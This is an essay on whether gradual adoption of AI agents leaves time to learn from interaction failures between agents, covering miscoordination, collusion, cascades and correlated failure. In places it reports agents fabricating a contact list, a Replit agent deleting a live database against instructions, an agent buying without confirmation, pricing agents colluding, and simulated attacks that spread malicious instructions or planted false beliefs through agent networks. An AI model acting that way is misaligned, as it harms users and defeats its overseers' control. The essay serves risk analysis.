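# Whether gradual adoption of AI agents leaves time to learn from interaction failures

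## What interaction failures are and what it means to have time to learn from them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. This repetition distinguishes it from a chatbot that answers only once. An agent asked to book a flight to Sydney can search, find that the cheap fare has gone, try another day and pay. Companies now use agents to write code, process insurance claims and answer customers, and private users let them handle bookings and accounts. As agents become more common, they begin to interact. For example, one firm's agent sends a request to another firm's, or two agents edit the same document, and what each does then depends partly on the other.

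Some encounters between AI agents will go badly in ways that nobody could have found by examining the agents one at a time. People disagree about how much time there will be to learn from these failures. Some expect agents to spread slowly enough for early failures to teach developers, firms and regulators what to fix. Others expect failures to come too fast, or to appear only once large numbers of agents are interacting. A third group thinks time helps little unless institutions use it. "Time" and "adoption" each have several meanings in this debate, and a claim can easily be right under one meaning and wrong under another.

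### A buyer, a seller and a delivery date

For example, a company that needs forty servers might use a buying agent that runs on one AI company's model to negotiate with a supplier's selling agent that runs on another's. The agents agree on a price and a "delivery" date of 1 March, which means the day the servers arrive in the buyer's system but the day they leave the warehouse in the seller's. Both agents passed their own companies' tests and followed their instructions. The servers arrive nine days late, after the buyer has switched off the old ones.

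This is an interaction failure, a harmful outcome produced by how two or more agents affect each other, which testing each agent alone would not reveal. It is also a cross-developer interaction, meaning that the agents are built on models from different companies, so no single company can test or observe the whole. The servers are invented, but *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the mechanism, in which two agents can exchange a valid form even though a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" means something different on each side.

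Not every bad deal between two agents is an interaction failure. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent with permission to spend $20,000. During a negotiation that lasts several days, its owner realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The harm crosses a company boundary, which makes it hard to undo, but a tester could have found this fault with the buying agent alone, by changing its limit halfway through a task. Better testing of single agents would deal with this case, but it would not help with the servers.

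Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote in an earlier Gradient Institute guide, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Yet developers build and test their systems in isolation, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

### The main kinds

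The late servers are a case of miscoordination, in which agents with a common goal fail to fit their actions together. Hammond and colleagues deliberately produced another case by giving extra training to two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. One copy learned American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right to let an ambulance through, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), while copies without the extra training failed twice. Each specialised model was correct by its own rules, so testing either one alone would not have caught the problem. Because the models are old, these figures are weak evidence of how often today's agents would fail like this.

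Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict, where agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. Their example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. In such cases, a more capable agent may be better at the behavior that causes the conflict.

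Errors also spread between agents. In another experiment by Hammond and colleagues, a model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite the model tried to answer factual questions about the original article, and its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version. Agents can also accept another agent's invention as fact. Reid and colleagues describe an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list.

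Malicious instructions can spread by the same routes, but with someone directing them. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and others in which one doctored image, introduced into a network of up to a million agents, spread through their ordinary exchanges until it had compromised all of them. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if every compromised agent compromises one more in each round, twenty rounds are enough for a million.

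Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group, and it doesn't require a conspiracy. Suppose several shops on an online marketplace each tell a pricing agent to maximise profit. Over many price changes, each agent learns that rivals match every cut and tend to follow every rise. Prices gradually rise and stay high, even though the agents have exchanged no messages and no shop has broken a promise. The shops gain and customers pay more, so the firms that hold the evidence have little reason to look for it.

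Another interaction failure is correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at the same moment because they run on the same model. Copies of one agent share the same blind spots, so their judgements vary less than those of human clerks. Using different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agents can also act in unison without making any error. If thousands of buying agents watch the same energy prices, one supplier's small discount may attract all of them at once. The supplier then raises its price to cope with the demand, and they all switch to the next supplier.

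### The learning loop

Learning from an interaction failure takes five steps: the failure occurs, someone notices it, someone traces its cause, someone devises a fix, and the fix comes into general use. This sequence is the learning loop, and the loop time is the time from the first step to the last. If a failure goes unnoticed for a year, that year counts toward the loop time.

Some kinds of failure take much longer to notice than others. In 2011, as Hammond and colleagues recall, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Anyone who saw the page knew that something was wrong. If the bots had settled at 10% above a fair price, the page would have looked normal. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, draw a similar contrast on the scale of a society, between a sudden catastrophe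 such as a blackout and slow erosion such as the growth of political polarisation through social media. People notice a blackout immediately, but they may argue for years about whether slow erosion is an incident at all.

Interaction failures differ from ordinary software faults most in how hard they are to trace. Reid and colleagues list several reasons tracing can fail. The record may have gaps, or it may be complete but too tangled for anyone to pick out the decisive step. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. All of these problems are worse when more than one company is involved, since each keeps its own logs. In the server example, both logs show the date as 1 March, so an investigator who compared them would find no discrepancy. To see the fault, she would need a record of how each agent interpreted the date, which is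 among the records Reid and colleagues recommend keeping.

The fix for the servers, defining "delivery", is easy to devise. But neither company can impose a definition on the other, and a definition that binds these two doesn't help the next pair of companies. Some fixes spread quickly, as when a developer updates a model that thousands of customers reach through its servers, but a change that needs competitors to agree on wording is slow. Other firms can also copy a fix only if they have heard about the failure. Reid and colleagues find that real-world data on agent failures remains scarce, because general incident databases record harms once they become public, and firms worried about their reputations don't disclose the subtler failures they discover in-house.

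### Time inside an incident and time between incidents

"Will there be time?" can refer to two periods. The first is the time during an incident when somebody could still stop it, which may be seconds or days. The second is the time between incidents, when a fix could spread before the same failure happens again on a larger scale. This is best measured in months.

Slow adoption directly affects only the time between incidents. A hospital that waits three years before it uses agents has three more years to learn from other people's mistakes. Once it starts, its agents will run just as fast as if it hadn't waited, and a failure among them can still spread faster than a human can intervene, as Reid and colleagues warn. To lengthen the time inside an incident, people can require a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, or a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final.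 They can also install a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when it crosses a set limit. Slow adoption may help indirectly, by giving people longer to put such measures in place and by keeping the number of agents in any one cascade small.

Having plenty of time during an incident also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it well. The agents searched for the imaginary contact list for four days, even though humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist, until a person stepped in.

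### How much exposure grows before the fix arrives

Whether there is enough time between incidents to learn from them depends on how exposure changes in the meantime. Exposure is how much harm a given failure could do at a given moment, and it grows with the number of agents, their permissions and their links. The fault in the server deal would be the same if ten thousand companies bought their hardware this way, but the exposure would be greater.

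Suppose that exposure doubles every D months and that the learning loop takes L months. During one pass of the loop exposure doubles L/D times, so it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

before the fix is in place. Let the loop take twelve months. If exposure doubles every 24 months, the factor is 2^(12/24), or about 1.4, and the fix arrives in a world much like the one in which the failure occurred. If exposure doubles every 4 months, the factor is 2^(12/4), which is 8.

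The factor describes exposure at the end of the loop. The total harm over the loop grows less steeply. If the unfixed failure recurs in proportion to exposure, that total is (D/ln 2) × (2^(L/D) − 1), measured in months of harm at the starting rate. For a twelve-month loop, the total is 12 months with no growth, about 14 with D = 24, and about 40 with D = 4.

The factor depends only on the ratio of L to D. A two-month loop with exposure doubling every 4 months gives the same factor, 1.4, as a twelve-month loop with exposure doubling every 24 months. So we can't tell from the speed of adoption alone whether there is time to learn, because that also depends on how long the loop takes.

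These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and the formula assumes steady growth, so it fails if exposure jumps suddenly. Suppose exposure is doubling every 24 months, and in the seventh month a software update links agents that used to run separately and multiplies exposure by ten. Exposure then grows by a factor of 14 over the year instead of 1.4, and the first six months of data would have shown no sign of the jump. Hammond and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss phase transitions, in which a gradual change in a network's connections triggers an abrupt change in how the whole network behaves. They mention that a developer's update could cause one by inadvertently connecting a vast number of agents.

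### What "adoption" measures

Strictly, adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process by which the level of adoption rises. In practice a claim about the adoption of agents may concern any of four quantities:

- how many people or firms use agents;
- how intensively they use them;
- how much autonomy they give them, that is, how much the agents do without a human's approval;
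- how many agents are linked to each other.

A survey that asks firms whether they use agents measures only how many do. A bank whose staff try a coding assistant once a month and a bank whose agents settle claims without supervision would both answer yes.

The distinction matters because exposure depends on all four. As a crude model, let exposure be the product of the number of users, the tasks each user delegates, the share of those tasks that run without approval, and the number of other agents each agent can reach. If each of these doubles every 24 months, their product doubles every six months. Over a twelve-month loop, exposure then grows by a factor of 4, while the number of users grows by a factor of only 1.4. Real quantities will not multiply so neatly (a firm that doubles its use of a harmless agent adds little exposure), but exposure can grow quickly even when the headline figure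 grows slowly.

The four can also advance at different rates. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, many were running several agents but few had deliberately connected them, though agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Deliberate connections therefore lagged well behind use. Firms in this position can close the gap without any new adopters by connecting the agents they already have.

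## The case that slow adoption leaves time to learn

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the fullest case for expecting enough time. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and Narayanan gave the same timescale in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. Their subject is AI in general rather than failures between agents. Applied to such failures, their argument has five steps:

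1. Inventing an AI method, building products with it, adopting them and spreading them through society all happen at different speeds, and the spread is slow.
2. It is slowest where errors are costly.
3. New systems therefore make their early mistakes in small or unimportant settings, where people can find the faults.
4. Markets and regulators then force companies to fix those faults.
5. So the fixes arrive before much depends on the systems.

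If this is right, exposure grows little during each pass of the learning loop wherever a failure would be serious.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" for new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for the products that companies build with them. A company can release a new product worldwide overnight, but people still have to change how they work, and firms may have to reorganise. Electrification is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

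Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in a survey that found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, compared with 20% for personal computers three years after their mass-market launch. Most people used generative AI rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

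These figures are good evidence that habits change slowly, but weaker evidence about exposure to interaction failures. The survey covered generative AI as a whole, not agents specifically, and work hours measure only the time people spend using AI. They don't include the time an agent spends negotiating with suppliers overnight. A software update can also connect agents to each other without their owners changing how they work.

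Narayanan and Kapoor concede that new AI capabilities reach everyone at once, whereas people who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while prices fell and connections improved. They think this change has made diffusion only slightly faster, because most people who could use a new capability decide not to.

They also say that their argument would hold even if AI research progressed much faster, because the bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. But in the follow-up essay they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve their own design, which is called recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) still defended the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. An August 2026 essay, listed on the *At a glance* page of their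 newsletter, reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

### Where mistakes are expensive

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that diffusion is slowest in high-stakes work, citing their earlier review of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as forecasts of criminal or insurance risk. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that developers can't anticipate how a complex model will behave in every setting. Another is regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices.

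Medicine also shows how a high adoption figure can mislead. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

The main obstacle to rapid adoption of agents is what Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far companies could expand each round of testing on real roads.

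In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this gap. They tested agents that used 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. Some tasks required browsing the web and working with files. In others, the agent handled customer service for an airline and could change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

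To measure consistency, they took the share p of runs in which an agent succeeded at a task and calculated

(2p − 1)^2

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The score measures how predictably an agent fails separately from how often it fails, which matters to anyone deciding what to let it do alone.

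Overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in the general tasks. Recent models broke fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They think coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reviews the output. The researchers acknowledge that two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and a different agent design might have given different results.

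Unreliability may also slow adoption less over time. In *New Paper* (2026), a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that reliability would reach 100% in three years if it kept rising at the same rate. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They think unpredictable errors would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that current agents are on course to reach that level.

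Unreliability doesn't always stop companies from releasing agents. Rabanser and colleagues themselves mention that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against instructions and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without its user's confirmation.

Caution about serious errors works only if people can tell beforehand which errors will be serious, and this is harder with interaction failures. People know that a missed case of sepsis can kill, but they don't usually hold back a pricing agent for fear of its effect on the price of shampoo, even though a market full of such agents can overcharge millions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear, as happened when regulators put new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010. Governments would then be learning after a failure, so this approach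 works only if the first failure is bearable.

The reliability gap also concerns individual agents. If developers close it, firms will have good reason to let agents work unsupervised, even though nobody will have learned how agents affect each other. Both agents in the server deal could have had perfect reliability scores. More consistent agents might even make correlated failure worse.

### What early failures teach

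Epic, which supplies medical records software to hospitals, built a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In the test data, the tool could therefore partly infer the diagnosis from the treatment, but a useful warning has to come before treatment.

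Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to show why AI spreads slowly in medicine, and it also supports their claim that real use exposes faults that testing misses. But it doesn't show that those faults come to light before a system is widely used. The title of the study they cite, which Wong and colleagues published in August 2021, describes the tool as "widely implemented". Fourteen months later, in October 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the tool. So the tool was widely used before it was fixed, even though the fault was in one company's product and had an identifiable cause.

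Their better argument is that a system normally has to perform well on minor tasks before an organisation trusts it with important ones. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before giving it anything important to run. Similarly, an organisation would never let a buying agent purchase servers if the agent kept misreading prices for office supplies.

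AI developers make a related argument for releasing their systems in stages. OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, learns from how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt and to regulate while the stakes are relatively low.

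OpenAI's argument relies on small steps in capability from one release to the next, while Narayanan and Kapoor's relies on slow uptake after each release. Small steps in capability don't keep exposure small by themselves, because a model only slightly better than its predecessor can still reach hundreds of millions of people in a day. Also, when an OpenAI agent interacts with another developer's agent, OpenAI has the records of only one side.

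Gradual trust has a similar limit. A firm that moves its buying agent step by step from ordering paperclips to ordering servers can learn a great deal about that agent, but much less about the thousands of selling agents it will deal with. Other firms decide by their own standards how far to trust those agents, and may change them at any time. A trial small enough to be safe may also involve too few agents to produce the failure.

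Lessons may also spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so each sector, and sometimes each firm, has to learn by its own trial and error. Privacy concerns also discourage firms from sharing data with AI companies. They cite these obstacles as reasons AI will spread slowly, but the same obstacles slow the spread of fixes. Suppose they lengthen both the doubling time of exposure and the learning loop from 12 months to 24. The ratio L/D is still 1, so exposure still doubles by the time the fix is in place. Slow adoption leaves more time to learn only if the obstacles slow the spread of agents more than the spread of lessons.

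### What forces companies to fix faults

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that unsafe companies lose out comes from self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously, was open about safety and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, also aggressive, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but it was still unclear how it would fare when they wrote.

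They believe safety caused much of this difference in success. The loss of Cruise's licence makes that plausible, though four companies are a small sample. It also means that Cruise faced more than market pressure, since a regulator had the power to take its cars off the road.

This fits their wider view, because they don't claim that markets alone ensure safety. American steamboat companies in the 19th century, and meatpackers after them, competed at the expense of safety because other people suffered the harm. In their account, companies stop competing this way once regulation makes them pay for the harm they cause.

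Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently. Critics blame its recommendation algorithms for many social ills, yet competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely on recommendations more, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor explain much of the difference by how easily harm can be traced to a company. When a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, it is clear whose car it was, and that company's reputation suffers immediately. Social media companies don't face the same immediate damage because researchers still disagree about how much harm their feeds have done. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car people didn't hold manufacturers responsible for safety.

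Some interaction failures would resemble transport accidents. If delivery robots from two companies collided in the street, there would be witnesses and wreckage, and investigators could demand both sets of logs. But many would be more like the harms from social media. In the server deal each company can blame the other, and collusion between pricing agents may go unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation implies that pressure to fix a fault will be weakest where nobody can attribute the harm to a particular company. They expect future uses of AI to include both types, and they recommend gathering evidence early, before harms become hard to reverse.

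### Whether fixes come before dependence

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that adoption might still become so fast that regulators can't step in until it is too late, but they wrote in April 2025 that they had seen no example of this in consequential tasks, even unregulated ones. They called the adoption rate of new applications "a key metric to track". They also accept that regulation is too slow even if adoption doesn't speed up.

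A single company could also become too important to fail safely. They give the example of an agent that controls almost every consumer device, misbehaves, and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. The company might go out of business afterwards, but the harm would already be done. They consider this concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents and want policy to promote competition and decentralisation. Heavy reliance on one piece of software has caused trouble before, when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

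Decentralisation limits the damage that one company's mistake can do. It should also reduce correlated failure, though perhaps not by much, given how often different models make the same error. But more suppliers mean more dealings between different companies' agents, which give the agents more opportunities to misunderstand each other. The two meanings of "delivery" conflicted in a dealing of this kind. If one company supplied every buying and selling agent, it could fix the definition for all of them at once.

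Narayanan and Kapoor's broader policy is resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They favour resilience because AI's risks are hard to establish before people use it. Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which would restrict powerful AI to a few actors. Narayanan argues in the slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that such restrictions make shocks more sudden when they do come.

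In the follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that resilience also applies to gradual, diffuse harms, and that they should have made this clearer from the start. They argue that a technology's social effects emerge from complex interactions between the technology and people, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone and institutions will have to react to surprises. This weakens the claim that fixes will arrive before dependence is widespread, because some surprises will come before the fixes. Their argument then needs only the less demanding claim that society can absorb the early failures and recover.

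Resilience may suit interaction failures because some defences work even if nobody understands the cause. The original essay gives the example of phishing, where a criminal uses AI to study an employee's online profiles and write a convincing email. Each step may look innocent, and the model that writes the email doesn't have access to the whole plan. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters and browser protections. The same applies to agents. If the buyer of the forty servers had banned switching off old machines until the new ones were running, the late delivery would have done little harm, even if nobody discovered that "delivery" had two meanings.

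A rule like this doesn't help with prices that creep upward unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for early warning and mandatory reporting are more relevant to such harms, but a shop can't report collusion between pricing agents if it has noticed only that its profits rose.

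## The case that interaction failures could outrun the lessons

Even if people adopt AI slowly, interaction failures might do great harm before anyone has learned to prevent them. Hammond and colleagues describe in detail how this could happen, though their own conclusion is cautious. They call for urgent work on the risks and don't predict that it will come too late. The mechanisms they describe support a stronger argument with five premises:

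1. Some failures don't occur until there are enough agents, or enough links between them (theory and simulation).
2. Copies of one model fail together (tests of models).
3. Failures spread faster than people can intervene (observed among trading algorithms, simulated among agents that run on language models).
4. The number of linked agents can jump (mostly reasoning).
5. No developer can test the combination in advance (theory and small demonstrations).

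If all five are true, a failure might never appear in small trials and then do serious damage the first time it happens, with no milder, earlier failure to learn from.

### Failures that need a crowd

Suppose one company's agent picks up a false report that a supplier has gone bankrupt and passes it on. Each agent deals with k others, and each of those accepts the report with probability p. One agent therefore misleads kp others on average, and each of them misleads kp more. If kp is below 1, the chain dies out. The average number of agents it reaches, including the first, is

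1 / (1 − kp)

Let p be 0.1. If each agent deals with five others, a false report reaches two agents on average. If each deals with nine, it reaches ten. With twelve, kp is 1.2 and the formula no longer applies. About one report in three spreads through much of the network, even though no agent has become less reliable. The numbers are invented, but epidemiologists reason about infections in the same way. Darius and colleagues compare the spread of a new computer virus to a pandemic with no vaccine.

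Hammond and colleagues cite mathematical work on other thresholds. Leonardos and Piliouras studied agents that learn by trial and error, and found that changing how much the agents experiment can abruptly shift which behavior the group settles into. Other researchers have shown that in some models chaos becomes typical as the number of learning agents grows, so tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. But Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in the most advanced AI systems when they wrote in early 2025. They also acknowledge that most research on these instabilities uses small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms.

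An optimist can reply that thresholds often give warning when links increase slowly. In the bankruptcy example, the average chain grows from two agents to five, and then to ten, before any report can spread across the network. Anyone who measured the chains during that growth would notice the trend. A jump from five links per agent straight to twelve would give no such warning.

### Copies that fail together

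Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models. Models from different companies may also share faults, because their training data overlaps and may include text written by other models.

Shared faults can concentrate failures on the same days without making them more common overall. Suppose 1,000 agents each make a serious error on 1% of days. If the errors are independent, about ten agents fail every day, and their owners regularly learn small lessons. If all the agents run on one model and fail on the same days, nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and then all 1,000 fail at once. The average is still ten failures a day, but the owners might see no failures for months.

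Shared faults also weaken the common safeguard of having one agent check another's work. If three reviewing agents each miss 5% of errors independently, all three miss only one error in 8,000, but if they all miss the same errors, that rises to one in 20. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues call this kind of vulnerability "monoculture collapse". They also describe conformity bias, where agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of judging independently.

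The best evidence for correlated failure is the comparison of more than 350 models described earlier, but it measured answers to questions rather than harmful actions.

Shared models also help with learning, because one update can repair every copy. To reduce the danger, Hammond and colleagues suggest using more varied models, watching for correlated behavior and releasing updates gradually. But variety may also cause problems. Darius and colleagues constructed scenarios for a smart grid, an electricity network that AI agents help run, and identified market chaos caused by differences among agents as one danger.

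### Spread that is too fast to stop

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because automated traders were reacting to each other. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to this flash crash but didn't cause it. Hammond and colleagues attribute the speed of automated trading to competition, since a firm that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. They expect autonomous agents to have a similar advantage elsewhere over systems that keep a human involved.

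For agents that run on language models, the evidence comes from simulated attacks. Hammond and colleagues describe the doctored image that could compromise a million agents, as well as work by Lee and Tiwari, who used plain text to give an agent malicious instructions that it then forwarded to others. Ju and others altered a model's internal parameters so that it treated a false claim as knowledge. The claim spread through a group chat and persisted in the stored information that the agents consulted. An attacker started the spread in each case, so these experiments are evidence that failures can spread in these ways, but they don't measure how often this would happen by accident.

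Delays and circuit breakers could give people more time to respond to failures. Trading stopped temporarily during the 2010 crash, and Hammond and colleagues propose similar compulsory pauses for AI agents, or an automatic return to earlier strategies. A one-day delay would do little harm in the purchase of forty servers. In a faster market, a firm that slowed its own agents would lose out, so the rule would have to bind its competitors too. Someone would also have to know what to monitor. A stock exchange can monitor prices, but it is much harder to detect whether thousands of agents are misunderstanding the word "delivery".

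### Sudden jumps in connections

A software update could connect existing agents, and Hammond and colleagues describe how cheaper transactions could also multiply the links between agents. A company that relies on its staff to negotiate may keep only a few suppliers, because each new one takes time. If agents make negotiating almost free, the company could deal with hundreds. Agents may also choose to deal with other agents rather than humans, because agents respond faster or cost less. In one harmless case, bots meant to improve discussions in an online forum talked among themselves and sidelined the human members.

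Similar pressures exist within a single company. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent handling new employees must coordinate with the agents that set up their computer accounts and pay, so connecting them directly saves time. Suppose ten departments have ten agents each. While the departments are separate, there are 450 pairs of agents that could affect each other. Connecting all the departments raises that number elevenfold, to 4,950, without adding any agents.

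This is plausible, but the forum is a tiny example, and the systems Hammond and colleagues knew of in early 2025 were still rare and often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most people ignore new capabilities. That is a good reply if each owner has to decide to connect an agent, but a weaker one if a software supplier turns the connection on by default. Shared agent protocols could also make connecting much easier.

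### Combinations nobody can test

Hammond and colleagues give a mathematical example of why testing agents one at a time isn't enough. Q-learning is a simple method for training software by trial and error. Under modest conditions, a single learner is guaranteed to reach the best strategy, but several learners with partly conflicting goals can cycle between strategies without ever settling. A developer who tested one learner alone would correctly find that it worked, but would miss this failure.

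In a small demonstration with more modern systems, Fort connected OpenAI's language model, GPT-4, to its image generator, DALL-E 3, so that each model's output became the other's input. Whether the loop was stable depended on what he put in at the start.

Even tests of single agents are hard to interpret. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 sets of safety tests and ran twelve models on four of them. Agreement between the four resulting rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement is natural, because the four covered different dangers, including obeying harmful requests and following malicious instructions hidden in documents. But one good score doesn't prove that an agent is safe in general, let alone among other agents. Li and colleagues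 also say that single-agent tests can't predict collusion or cascading failures.

The number of combinations makes interactions between models even harder to test. Twenty models can form 15,504 groups of five, and an update to any model puts thousands of earlier test results in doubt. Developers also can't test their models with ones that competitors haven't released.

But testers can find the main kinds of failure without trying every combination. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with simulations and increasing real exposure in stages, while testers try to make the system fail. Hammond and colleagues suggest that small, cheap models could replace expensive agents in large simulations, if researchers can make them behave enough like the originals. These methods should catch many failures inside one company, the setting Reid and colleagues' guide assumes. They are less useful across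 companies, where nobody controls all the agents.

### Which premises the argument needs

A jump in connections does little harm if failures stay local. If a million buying agents suddenly gained access to new suppliers, and each misunderstanding spoiled only one order, many deliveries would be late, and there would be plenty of evidence about how to prevent such misunderstandings. Speed also matters little if the stakes are small. The two bots that priced a biology textbook at $24 million could have done so in a second without hurting anyone.

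Failures can outrun the lessons only if three things are true together. Tests must miss the failure. People must get too little warning from smaller failures, whether because those don't occur below some threshold, because copies of an agent fail all at once, or because exposure jumps before the fix is ready. The failure must then reach many agents, through contagion or a shared model. Only the sudden version of the argument requires speed, since price collusion can do damage slowly for years if nobody notices it.

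Beyond the five premises, the argument also assumes that the agents control something important enough for the first large failure to do great damage. This assumption conflicts most directly with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect adoption to be slowest where errors are very damaging. Hammond and colleagues reply, in effect, that some high-stakes uses have already arrived, citing groups of agents that trade million-dollar assets and others that recommend actions to military commanders. They also expect agents to move into energy and transport networks.

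Few real cases support this argument. In 2025 Reid and colleagues described the governance of multi-agent systems as a new field with limited precedent and no established standards, and a year later they still found little data on real-world failures. That scarcity is weak evidence of safety, because large groups of interacting agents were rare and companies had reasons to keep their failures private. The theory also predicts a quiet period before some of the worst failures.

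But a theory can't be tested if both accidents and their absence count as support for it. Pessimists should therefore say what would change their minds. A good candidate would be a finding that errors stay contained as researchers add agents and links between them. Experiments on groups of agents can investigate this.

### How experts rate the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

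One of the 24 risks was "multi-agent risks", which included conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in this one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would continue as before, and then assuming that both would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

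Multi-agent risks weren't among the five most severe risks if practices didn't change, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They also weren't among the five that the whole panel most often chose as a top concern. With precautions, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk and above 10% for only five. Multi-agent risks weren't among those five, so their estimate was between 5% and 10%.

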